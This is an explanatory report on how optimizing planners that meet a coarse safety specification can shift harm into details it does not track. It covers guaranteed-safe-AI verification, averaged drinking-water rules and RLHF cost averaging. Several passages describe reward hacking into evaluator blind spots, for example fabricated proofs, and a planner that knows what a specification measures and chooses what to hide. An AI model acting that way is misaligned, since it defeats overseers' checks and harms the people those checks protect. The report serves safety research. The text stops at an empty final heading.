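# How optimization can move harm into details that a safety specification does not track

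## Safety guarantees built on a simplified model of the world

A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects of a system's actions are acceptable. Engineers write it in the variables of a mathematical model, and every such model leaves out detail. A water utility might model the average water quality across a region but not the quality in each town. An AI system that plans the utility's operations could then meet every bound in the specification while one town drinks unsafe water. People who hope to make AI systems safe by proving things about them need to know whether a strong search for good plans makes such outcomes more likely.

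*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states that hope in general form. Its seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper starts from the limits of testing. Developers mostly check a new AI model by running evaluations and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke it into bad behaviour. A failure found this way is informative, but a clean result is weak evidence about the inputs nobody tried. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for what regulators already ask of aircraft and nuclear plants, a quantitative argument that the chance of a bad outcome is below a stated level.

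### World model, specification, verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a guarantee that three components produce together.

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. For each state of the world and each action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. (It gives a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right.)
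- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, where a policy is a rule that picks the system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The number could be the probability that nobody comes to harm.
- The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a range that people have agreed to permit.

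One example is a machine that synthesizes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxins, the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier checks each order's risk against a conservative limit. Without a world model, the verifier could check only properties of the system's inputs and outputs, such as whether a particular string ever appears. It could not check whether a sequence would make anyone ill, because that depends on the world outside the machine.

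The verifier does not have to provide certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which means a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier may not have covered every case but comes with a formula for how much it has left uncovered.

A guarantee of this kind holds only relative to the model, but there is a simple way to discount it for model error. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that a policy satisfies the specification over $n$ steps of the model. Then one should believe that the policy satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 90%. The discount accounts for wrong predictions but not for harm that the specification leaves out,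 since a policy can satisfy the specification with certainty in the real world and still do that harm.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up the idea in a £59 million programme. Its founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described a "gatekeeper" workflow. AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and other models search for proofs. Training then shapes a controller so that the proofs can cover it, and the gatekeeper lets the controller act only within the agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one real domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. By April 2025, nine UK teams were working on the programme's applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop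 safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA later dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November of that year, Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now expected many of the needed abilities to arrive soon by default. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that £18 million moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the agency called off a planned second round of applications in physical systems and put £22 million into eight projects on proving software and hardware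 secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Starting with software puts the first demonstrations where simplified models probably cause the least trouble, since a model can in principle represent the state of a program exactly. But a model of the program can still leave out details of the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Ammann's list of later application domains includes electricity dispatch, epidemiology, and water and wastewater operations, where no model could include every detail.

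Other researchers also describe the modelling as unfinished. In its section on guaranteed safety by design, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists sound abstractions of physical laws among the things that remain hard to construct. These are simplified models whose predicted possibilities include everything the detailed system can do. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, based on learned world models that people can also analyse formally. It cites early results in support, including models learned with a measurable abstraction error, roughly the gap between the simplified model and the system it represents.

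### Why world models are coarse

The *fine state* is the full detail of a situation, including whatever the world model leaves out. The *coarse state* is the set of values of the variables that the world model tracks. A model's *resolution* is the level of detail below which it treats different situations as the same. In the formally verified systems that attackers broke into, the programs were part of the coarse state, and the physical behaviour of the chips was below the resolution.

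One reason world models leave out detail is that verification takes a lot of computation. The most ambitious world models that Dalrymple and colleagues consider are formally verified abstractions of the basic laws of physics, and they expect that producing and checking such models would take immense computation. They suggest building the models in layers, much as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Ammann similarly argues that physical systems controlled by neural networks have state spaces too large for methods designed for hand-written programs.

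Missing data would limit these guarantees even if computation were unlimited. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured and can't be deduced from physics. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple advised against early applications in which the main difficulty is "making sufficiently detailed measurements". This is a sensible way to choose a demonstration, but it is also an admission that many domains have this problem.

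People must also be able to read the model. In the founding thesis, the world model is the root of trust for the whole certificate, so teams of humans must audit it. A model with a million variables may predict better but be impossible to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that modelling human behaviour, in particular, forces a trade-off between accuracy and legibility. They propose that the model specify a set of behaviours a person might show and that the verifier check the specification against each of them.

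They remark in a footnote that a more abstract state space may make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, but its predictions may be less accurate. A coarse model, they say, must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. It should also model all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a model of average water quality would do this if it sometimes predicted a worse average than the true one but never a better one.

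Both requirements take the specification as given. If the specification refers only to a regional average, then a model of that average is granular enough, and an effect that leaves the average unchanged is not relevant. The model can therefore fully meet the standard even though the verifier cannot detect differences between towns. A defender of the framework could correctly blame the specification, since the granularity requirement would have forced the modellers to track towns if the specification had mentioned them. But then the people who write specifications have to foresee which details will matter and have the resources to track them.

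### A filter and a ranking

A safety specification differs from the objective that an AI system pursues. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely. They exclude unbounded scores, for which more is always better, because complete satisfaction should "relieve optimisation pressure", that is, how strongly a search favours high-scoring plans. If two plans both satisfy the specification, it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

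Something else has to choose among them. People want the system to do a job, and the founding thesis accordingly has the AI models define measures of task success alongside the safety criteria. This report uses *task value* for whatever the optimizer is asked to increase, such as output or savings, and *passing plan* for a plan that meets the specification as checked on the world model. The specification filters the plans and the task value ranks those that get through. In symbols, the optimizer looks for

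$$\max_{p \in P} V(p),$$

where $P$ is the set of passing plans and $V(p)$ is the task value of plan $p$.

Ranking the plans that pass is also important to the programme. Dalrymple argued in the founding thesis that a system's safety does not matter unless people will accept the system as a substitute for less safe alternatives, and he set the goal of beating existing operations on performance as well as robustness. The planner should therefore search for the best plan that passes. This search optimizes over everything that affects the task value, which may include parts of the fine state that the specification does not mention. The framework paper warns of a related danger, that a stand-in for harm can stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law), and concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the planner is strong. The present case is slightly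 different, because the planner is optimizing for something else and only has to stay inside the bound.

### A planner for 100 districts

In a hypothetical example, a planner supplies water to 100 districts of 10,000 people each. Untreated water carries 60 units of a contaminant per litre, and treatment lowers the concentration but costs money. Water is harmful to drink at 50 units per litre or more and harmless below that, though real contaminants seldom have so sharp a threshold. The world model tracks only the mean concentration over the region, and the specification requires that mean to be at most 10. The planner picks the cheapest plan that meets the specification.

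Write $x_i$ for the concentration in district $i$. The parts of the framework then look like this:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Fine state | the 100 concentrations $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ |
| Coarse state | the mean $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_i x_i$ |
| Safety specification | $\bar{x} \le 10$ |
| Task value | money saved on treatment |

The bound looks strict because it is a fifth of the harmful concentration and a sixth of the untreated one. A plan that gives every district water with exactly 10 units of the contaminant passes and harms nobody. Any other plan with a mean of 10 also passes, however unevenly it spreads the contaminant, because the model does not represent differences between districts.

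Suppose also that the model predicts the mean perfectly and that the proof contains no mistake. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors can enter at other stages, from observation and memory to execution and feedback. The water example has no errors at any stage, yet we still don't know what happens to the people in each district.

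A real utility could track 100 numbers, but the example stands in for cases where tracking the finer description is infeasible. The number of possible states grows quickly with detail. Rounded to whole units, a mean between 0 and 60 has 61 possible values, while the 100 concentrations together have $61^{100}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{178}$. A verifier that checks states one at a time can check every value of the mean, but not every combination of concentrations.

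The remaining question is which of the passing plans the planner will choose. One view is that a capable optimizer facing only coarse bounds will tend to choose plans that do harm in the details left out, or to small groups of people. The other is that a bound on coarse variables usually limits the details too, so a plan that passes the check will seldom do much harm in details that the check doesn't track.

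## What a bound on averages and totals leaves open

The water planner's specification limits only the regional mean, and many different situations produce the same mean. The *compatible fine states* of a coarse state are all the fine states that share it, a set mathematicians call a fibre. A regional mean of 10 is compatible with every list of 100 district concentrations that adds up to 1,000, such as 10 units in every district, or 50 units in twenty districts and none in the other eighty.

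Some coarse states are compatible with more fine states than others. A mean of 0 has only one, because concentrations can't be negative, and a mean of 60 has only one, with untreated water everywhere. Means in between have a great many.

A coarse bound can leave harm open in two ways, which need different treatment. With *uneven distribution*, the specification limits the average or total of a harm, or of the exposure that causes it, and leaves only the distribution across people free. This happens in the water example if the contaminant ends up in a few districts. With *omitted harm*, the model leaves out a kind of harm, such as lead exposure when the treatment chemicals also corrode lead pipes and the model has no variable for lead. The bound on the contaminant puts some limit on how unevenly it can be distributed, but it does not limit lead.

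### How far an average protects a group

The limit on uneven distribution comes from Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory. Take $N$ people, where person $i$ suffers harm $h_i \ge 0$, and suppose the mean harm is at most $e$. Let $k$ be the number of people who suffer at least $t$. Those $k$ people together suffer at least $kt$, and nobody else can bring the total down, because no harm is negative. The total is at most $Ne$, so $kt \le Ne$, and therefore

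$$\frac{k}{N} \le \frac{e}{t}.$$

In words, if mean harm is at most $e$, the share of people at level $t$ or above is at most $e/t$. The same reasoning covers a group that makes up a share $w$ of the population. Its $wN$ members can't suffer more than the whole total $Ne$, so their mean harm is at most

$$\frac{Ne}{wN} = \frac{e}{w}.$$

The inequality holds for any quantity that can't go below zero, including concentrations. With a mean of at most 10 and harm starting at 50, at most $10/50$ of the 100 districts, or 20, can have harmful water. The list with 50 units in twenty districts, home to 200,000 residents, and none elsewhere reaches this maximum, so a limit on the mean alone can't guarantee fewer.

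The group limit weakens quickly as the group shrinks:

| Group's share of the region | People | Highest mean concentration that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 50 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Untreated water carries only 60 units, so the bound allows any group smaller than a sixth of the region to receive completely untreated water. The planner's specification could protect every district through the mean, but only with a limit below 0.5, since one district at 50 and ninety-nine at 0 average 0.5. That limit would be more than twenty times as strict as the original, and it would also forbid giving everyone water with 1 unit, which harms nobody.

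A bound on the number of people harmed has the same weakness. Suppose the specification allows at most 1% of the region's million residents to fall ill. A plan that makes everyone in a single district of 10,000 people ill would pass.

The value $e/w$ is a worst case, and the actual distribution may be much milder. One can check by measuring the average harm among the worst-off share of people, known as the conditional value at risk. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which concerns training classifiers to work for groups that the training data does not label, explains that the worst average over all groups of a given size is an upper bound on the average for any particular group of about that size, even if nobody knows who belongs to it.

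But the small groups that an average protects least are also the hardest to measure. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proves a bound on the estimation error that grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the group's share, and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the share halves, keeping the same error bound takes four times as much data.

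### Averages in drinking-water rules

Real water systems have had this problem. Chlorine kills microbes but reacts with other matter in the water to form byproducts that may raise the risk of cancer. Under a 1998 rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged each water system by its yearly average byproduct level across the whole system. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006) cites national survey data suggesting that some customers got water with elevated byproduct levels even though their system complied. Some of these levels were far above the legal limit, and some customers received water with elevated levels consistently.

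EPA responded by making the coarse state finer. Compliance now depends on the average at each monitoring location over the previous four quarters, which EPA (2020) calls the locational running annual average. According to guidance from the State of Oregon, a single location above the limit puts the whole system in violation.

The new measure still averages over time. For trihalomethanes, a regulated group of byproducts, the limit is 80 parts per billion. One quarter at 320 and three at zero would average 80. That is an extreme case, but the averaging matters because regulators suspect that short-term exposure to high levels can cause miscarriage. The 2006 rule also defines separate "operational evaluation levels" to help lower peaks.

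### When good results can offset bad ones

Markov's inequality fails if harm can be negative, which some specifications for language models allow. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model on human feedback with two scores for each reply, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. The paper's ideal constraint would bound the cost of every possible reply, but this is hard to guarantee, so its method bounds the expected cost instead. A reply counts as unsafe when its cost is above zero, and a very safe reply has a negative cost.

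*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two replies with costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its replies are unsafe. If costs can be arbitrarily negative, any share of replies short of 100% can be unsafe while the mean stays within the limit. If costs can't go below some floor $-L$, one can add $L$ to every cost and apply Markov's inequality. With a limit of $e$ on the mean, the share of replies with cost $t$ or more is then at most $(e+L)/(t+L)$. For example, with a limit of zero and a floor of −10, up to two thirds of the replies could have a cost of 5.

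Peng and colleagues also tested this in training, starting with a model that already met the average limit while nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training that penalized each unsafe reply did. In another comparison, they trained Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, with Safe RLHF. Its average cost fell to −6.92, well within the limit, yet the cost model still rated 23% of its replies unsafe. With their own method, the average cost reached −12.43 and about 9% of replies were rated unsafe.

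The average cost was still informative, since a lower average almost always came with a larger share of safe replies across the eight models in the table. These scores come from the same kind of learned cost model that guided the training, so they may overstate how safe the trained models are. GPT-4, judging replies to a mostly different set of prompts, rated a smaller share safe for every model, though it also ranked the new method first.

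Their method replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging, so safe replies can't pay for unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the same cut-off but applies it to the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C, 0)] \quad \text{compared with} \quad \max(\mathbb{E}[C], 0).$$

For costs of −10 and +5, the expression on the left gives 2.5 and the one on the right gives 0. The paper therefore says its method enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), other recent methods replace the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

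Absolute values can also keep gains from offsetting losses. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Its rule accepts a rewrite only if the agent gains enough on tasks it used to fail and its performance on tasks it used to handle changes little. That change is measured as the mean absolute difference in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true value is at most 0.02, at most 10% of the old tasks can shift by 0.2 or more. A limit on the plain average change would let the agent get much worse at many tasks as long as it improved enough on others.

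### A harm that the bound does not mention

In November 2000, the water supplier for Washington, D.C. switched from free chlorine to chloramines, which form fewer disinfection byproducts. EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* estimates that the switch reduced these byproducts by an average of 47%. But lead levels rose in many homes, and the city's water repeatedly exceeded the federal action level for lead until the end of 2004.

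EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, a summary from 2007, attributes most of the lead to the old pipes that connected homes to the water mains. In the 1990s, high doses of chlorine had probably coated the inside of these pipes with lead dioxide, which dissolves very little. The switch to chloramines probably turned the coating into a more soluble form, and the pH of the water was at times too low to keep that form from dissolving. When the city went back to chlorine for five weeks in 2004, lead fell by up to a factor of ten in some of the test homes, though EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from so little data.

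The byproduct limit could not have prevented this, however strict it was, and a stricter limit would have given the supplier a stronger reason to switch. With uneven distribution, by contrast, a strict enough limit on the average would protect every district.

The city found the lead because a separate rule tracked it. That rule requires the 90th percentile of samples from home taps to be no more than 15 micrograms per litre. This limits how many sampled homes can exceed that level, but not how far the worst tenth can exceed it.

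### Relocation of harm

So far, none of this shows that optimization makes things worse. To ask that question, we need to compare the optimizer's plan with something. Let $H(p)$ be the *hidden harm* of plan $p$, which means harm that depends on the fine state and that the specification does not register. Let $p^*$ be the optimizer's plan, and let $b$ be a *baseline plan*, an ordinary passing plan that somebody chose without strong search. The *relocation of harm* is the excess

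$$R = H(p^*) - H(b),$$

where both plans meet the same bound. If the baseline supplies every district with water at 10 units and the optimizer puts 50 units in twenty districts, then $H(b)$ is zero, $H(p^*)$ is 200,000 people, and so is the relocation.

A baseline with a mean of 6 would also pass, but then part of any excess might come from the larger amount of contaminant in the optimized plan. A baseline with the same mean as the optimizer's plan avoids this, because the two then differ only in details the model doesn't track.

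Dalrymple and colleagues also define harm by comparison. In an appendix, they propose that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Here, the baseline plan serves as the alternative. They want to check harm against the world model, but relocation has to be measured in the fine state because two compatible plans are indistinguishable in the world model.

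Under the definition, harm that would occur under any plan does not count as relocated. Suppose one district has a bad storage tank that makes 300 people ill under any plan. The harm is hidden, but it appears on both sides of the subtraction, so the relocation is zero. Similarly, a survey of concentrations can reveal hidden harm, such as the peaks that led EPA to change its rule, but showing relocation also requires knowing what the surveyed systems would have delivered under a different way of meeting the same limit. A plan with zero relocation is not necessarily acceptable, since the baseline itself may be harmful.

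A plan that reduces total harm while increasing the harm to one group is harder to classify. Say the baseline makes 10 people ill in each of 100 districts, 1,000 in all, and the optimized plan makes 500 people ill in a single district and none elsewhere. A specification that tracks only the total correctly registers an improvement but misses the increase from 10 to 500 in that district. The plan therefore relocates 490 illnesses onto the district, even though the region as a whole is better off. The definition doesn't settle the moral question of whether this trade is worth making. EPA faced a similar dilemma in Washington, where going back to chlorine might have lowered lead in some homes but raised the risk of cancer across the whole service area.

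Nearly any change of plan leaves some group worse off, so a critic who picks the group afterwards can nearly always find relocation. Fixing the groups in advance avoids this problem, as does comparing the worst-off district under each plan, whichever district that is. With the second method, a plan that only swaps which district suffers has a relocation of zero.

A plan that creates a new kind of harm also counts as relocation, because $H$ includes every harm that the specification does not track, although the word is a bit loose when nothing has moved from one person to another. The Washington case also depends heavily on the baseline. It's unclear whether staying with chlorine would have met the byproduct limit, because the highest quarterly average in 1999 was 84 parts per billion and the limit of 80 took effect in 2002. A better baseline is chloramines with orthophosphate, a corrosion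 inhibitor that the city added in 2004 and that brought lead back below the action level. Compared with this plan, the lead in the preceding years was an excess. But the supplier had picked a standard and relatively cheap treatment, not one found by a strong search, so the case is an example of omitted harm and only weak evidence about optimizers.

### Other ways a guarantee can fail

People may also suffer harm because the world model is wrong, the limit is too high or somebody has tampered with a sensor. In the water example, these problems look different once we compare the predicted, reported and true means:

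| Problem | Limit | Predicted mean | Reported mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation of harm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong world model | 10 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Limit too high | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Sensor tampering | 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 |

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. If optimization moves harm into details the specification does not track, no such sign would appear, because the mean would be exactly what the model predicted.

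If the limit is too high, even a plan that spreads the contaminant evenly harms everyone, so the baseline is as bad as the optimized plan. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, and people deliberating about a mean of 55 can see that it is above the harmful level. But the limit of 10 in the relocation case would look safe to them, and it would be safe if the planner spread the contaminant evenly.

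Tampering makes the reported mean false. The framework's proposed defence is hardware with a protocol that is sure to reveal failure or tampering. That defence doesn't help against relocation, where every sensor works properly.

The boundary between model error and relocation is less clear when sensors cover only some places. EPA found that the monitoring sites under its 1998 rule might not represent the higher concentrations elsewhere in the pipes, and its 2006 rule made utilities look for the sites with the highest levels. A planner might clean the water only near the sensors. If the specification limits the true regional mean, the world model is wrong to treat the sites as representative. If it limits the average of the sensor readings, the model is right about everything it tracks, and the harm in the other districts is relocation. An engineer investigating such a case therefore has to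 check which quantity the specification limits.

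## How picking the best plan changes what the specification does not track

A planner searches harder when it picks the best-scoring of a million plans than when it picks the better of two. The simplest measure of this optimization pressure is $n$, the number of passing plans from which the optimizer picks the best. The optimizer does not consider hidden harm, but the plan it picks may still have more or less of it than an ordinary plan, because whatever makes a plan score well may also make it more or less harmful.

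Researchers also measure optimization pressure by how small a share of candidates is kept. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a regulator who permits only states whose score reaches a threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats strong training of an AI model as sampling from the top share $\alpha$ of candidates, with $\alpha$ shrinking towards zero. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random plan from the top 0.1% scores on average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, close to the average of 3.24 for the best of 1,000 plans.

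### The best of n plans

Write $V$ for a plan's task value and $H$ for its hidden harm, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages over all passing plans. Suppose that $V$ and $H$ are jointly normal with correlation $r$, so that a scatter plot of the plans forms an oval cloud. A textbook chapter, *Joint Normal Distributions*, gives the property we need, which is that the expected value of one variable is a linear function of the other. In these units,

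$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid V = v] = r v.$$

The optimizer looks only at task value. So once we know the winner's task value, the fact that it won tells us nothing more about its hidden harm. Averaging over the winner's possible task values gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p^*)] = r\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A passing plan picked at random has an expected hidden harm of zero in these units, so $r\,m_n$ is also the expected relocation of harm against a random baseline.

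$m_n$ has no simple exact formula, but Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, uses numerical integration to get 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$. If $r = 0.3$, the best of 1,000 plans therefore has an expected hidden harm 0.97 standard deviations above average. If $r = 0$, selection does not change expected hidden harm, and if $r = -0.3$, selection lowers it by 0.97 standard deviations. Increasing $n$ makes any such change larger but does not reverse its direction.

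The size grows slowly. The table's value for 1,000 plans is the one given above, and the other values come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

| Plans compared | Expected maximum $m_n$ | Shift in hidden harm if $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.25 | +0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | +1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | +1.46 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | +1.83 |

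Searching a million plans instead of a thousand makes the shift only 50% larger. In this model, then, a modest search already causes most of the damage that a much more capable optimizer would.

Suppose ordinary passing plans make 1,000 people ill on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and the specification does not track these illnesses. With $r = 0.3$, the best of 1,000 plans would make about 1,194 people ill on average, and the best of a million about 1,292. The number of illnesses from the best of 1,000 still has a standard deviation of about 192, so there is roughly a 16% chance that this plan does less harm than the average plan. But the chance of more than 1,400 illnesses rises from 2.3% for an ordinary plan to about 14% for the best of 1,000.

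The cheapest plan will rarely be the most harmful one. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web essay, explains that unless the correlation is perfect, the chance that one candidate ranks first on both variables approaches $1/n$ as $n$ grows. It also warns against concluding that the variables are unrelated at the top, because the average of the second variable keeps rising. An auditor who finds that the cheapest plan is not the most harmful one therefore learns very little about $r$.

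Whether people lose overall depends on how much harm varies. If we can express savings and harm in a common unit, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_H$, the expected gain in net value from taking the best of $n$ plans is

$$(\sigma_V - r\,\sigma_H)\, m_n.$$

With $r = 0.3$, more search makes people worse off on balance only if harm varies more than about 3.3 times as much as savings. Below that ratio, the optimizer moves harm but still produces a net benefit, though not for the people harmed.

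### Three solutions to the water example

The water planner example shows how the correlation arises. The 100 districts start at 60 units each, or 6,000 in total, and the specification allows a total of 1,000. Extra cleaning costs money, so the cheapest plan removes exactly 5,000 units. The planner only has to decide how much to remove from each district.

Suppose first that the cost of removing a unit is constant within each district but differs between districts. If a cheap district still had some contaminant while the utility was treating a more expensive one, the planner could move one unit of treatment to the cheap district, which would lower the bill without changing the mean. So the planner cleans the cheapest district completely before moving to the next cheapest. Since $5{,}000 = 83 \times 60 + 20$, it cleans 83 districts completely and removes 20 units from one more. That leaves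 16 districts at 60 and one at 40, and 160,000 people drink harmful water.

Even tiny differences in cost can lead to this harm. Suppose the cost per unit rises in equal steps from 1.000 in the cheapest district to 1.099 in the most expensive. Removing 50 units from every district costs 5,247.5, and the cheapest plan costs 5,205.8. The planner harms 160,000 people to save 0.8% because its objective gives no weight to harm.

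Now suppose that costs are the same everywhere but rise steeply, because it is harder to remove contaminant from water that is already fairly clean. Let removing $y$ units cost $y^2/2$, so that the next unit costs about $y$. If one district has removed 55 units and another 45, moving a unit of treatment from the first to the second saves about 10. The planner keeps making such moves until every district removes 50 units and ends at 10. In fact the total cost of any plan with a mean of 10 works out as

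$$125{,}000 + 50 \times (\text{variance of the concentrations}),$$

so a less even plan always costs more. The plan with 16 untreated districts would cost 149,600, about 20% more than the even one. With these costs, stronger search protects people.

Finally, keep the rising costs but make them four times as high in 20 of the districts, perhaps because their treatment plants are old. The planner again treats until the next unit costs the same everywhere. If the expensive districts remove $y$ units each, the other 80 remove $4y$ each, so

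$$20y + 80 \times 4y = 340y = 5{,}000, \qquad y \approx 14.7.$$

The 20 expensive districts end at about 45.3 and the other 80 at about 1.2. This costs 26% less than treating every district equally. Nobody's water reaches the harmful level of 50, but 200,000 people get water with nearly 40 times the concentration everyone else gets. If costs were six times as high, the same calculation would give $500y = 5{,}000$, and the 20 districts would end at exactly 50 and the rest at zero.

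| Cost of treatment | Cheapest plan with a mean of 10 | People with harmful water |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per unit, different in each district | 16 districts at 60, one at 40, 83 at 0 | 160,000 |
| Rising, the same everywhere | all districts at 10 | 0 |
| Rising, four times as high in 20 districts | 20 at 45.3, 80 at 1.2 | 0 |
| Rising, six times as high in 20 districts | 20 at 50, 80 at 0 | 200,000 |

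With costs six times as high, the planner reaches the most harm that a mean of 10 permits, without aiming at harm. The specification, the objective and the quality of the search are the same in every row, so we can't tell which row we are in from the optimizer's capability alone. We also need to know what the plans cost. A theorem about attributes that an objective omits can establish which way they change by adding assumptions of this kind.

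In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They point out that a simplified evaluator gives the same score to quite different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. They hypothesise that training pushes models into these blind spots because high scores take less computation to reach there. In the terms used here, they expect $r$ to be positive wherever earning the score honestly is harder. That is plausible for proofs, but it needn't hold for every detail that an evaluator ignores.

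### Why a correlation of zero may not be enough

The formula $r\,m_n$ assumes joint normality, which can fail in the water example. Suppose again that costs are constant within each district. Half of the candidate plans give every district 10 units, and the other half leave 16 districts at 60 and one at 40, in districts picked at random. Since the untreated districts are random, the uneven plans cost the same on average as the even ones. The correlation between savings and harm is therefore zero, and the formula predicts that selection has no effect on harm.

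All the even plans cost the same, while the costs of the uneven plans vary, and about half of the uneven plans are cheaper than the even ones. Half of random plans are uneven, and therefore harmful, so each candidate has about a one in four chance of being an uneven plan that beats the even ones. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. Picking the best of ten therefore raises the chance of a harmful plan from 50% to about 94%, and with 100 candidates a harmful plan is almost certain.

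This can't happen with jointly normal variables, because the spread of task value is then the same at every level of harm. Here the harmful plans have the same average savings as the harmless ones but a wider spread, so picking the best of many plans makes a harmful choice more likely. An engineer who finds no correlation between harm and task value on ordinary plans should therefore also check whether the harmful plans vary more in task value.

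### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, the measure that the optimizer targets is task value, and the goal is *net value*, which is task value minus hidden harm in a common unit.

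Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can fail. In the *regressional* form, selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In their simple model the measure is the goal plus independent random noise, so the highest scores tend to have both a good goal value and high noise. They describe this form as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The correlation formula is a version of it, but it also shows the effect of their independence assumption. If hidden harm is independent of net value, it adds to task value, so its correlation with task value must be positive. When $r$ is zero or negative, as it is with equal and rising treatment costs, the measure is still inexact but selection doesn't favour harm.

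The *extremal* form occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. This form applies directly to the coarse bound. A mean of 10 is a good sign of safe water as long as utilities treat all districts roughly alike, but an optimizer can choose a plan that does not. The extremal form also covers the case of zero correlation, where savings do not predict harm among ordinary plans but strongly predict it among the cheapest.

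The *causal* form involves acting on the world, while the regressional and extremal forms need only selection. If an engineer uses a model of wind speeds to place many windmills, the windmills change the wind. A planner that carries out its plan also acts on the world, so this form can apply to it. Washington's switch to chloramines is a fair example, because after the switch a good byproduct reading no longer went along with low lead levels.

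In the *adversarial* form, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A planner that only minimizes cost isn't an adversary, since it has no goal of causing harm and no model of the people who wrote the specification. The adversarial form would apply if the planner, or the people running the utility, knew what the specification measured and used that knowledge to choose what to hide.

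### When more pressure helps, does nothing or hurts

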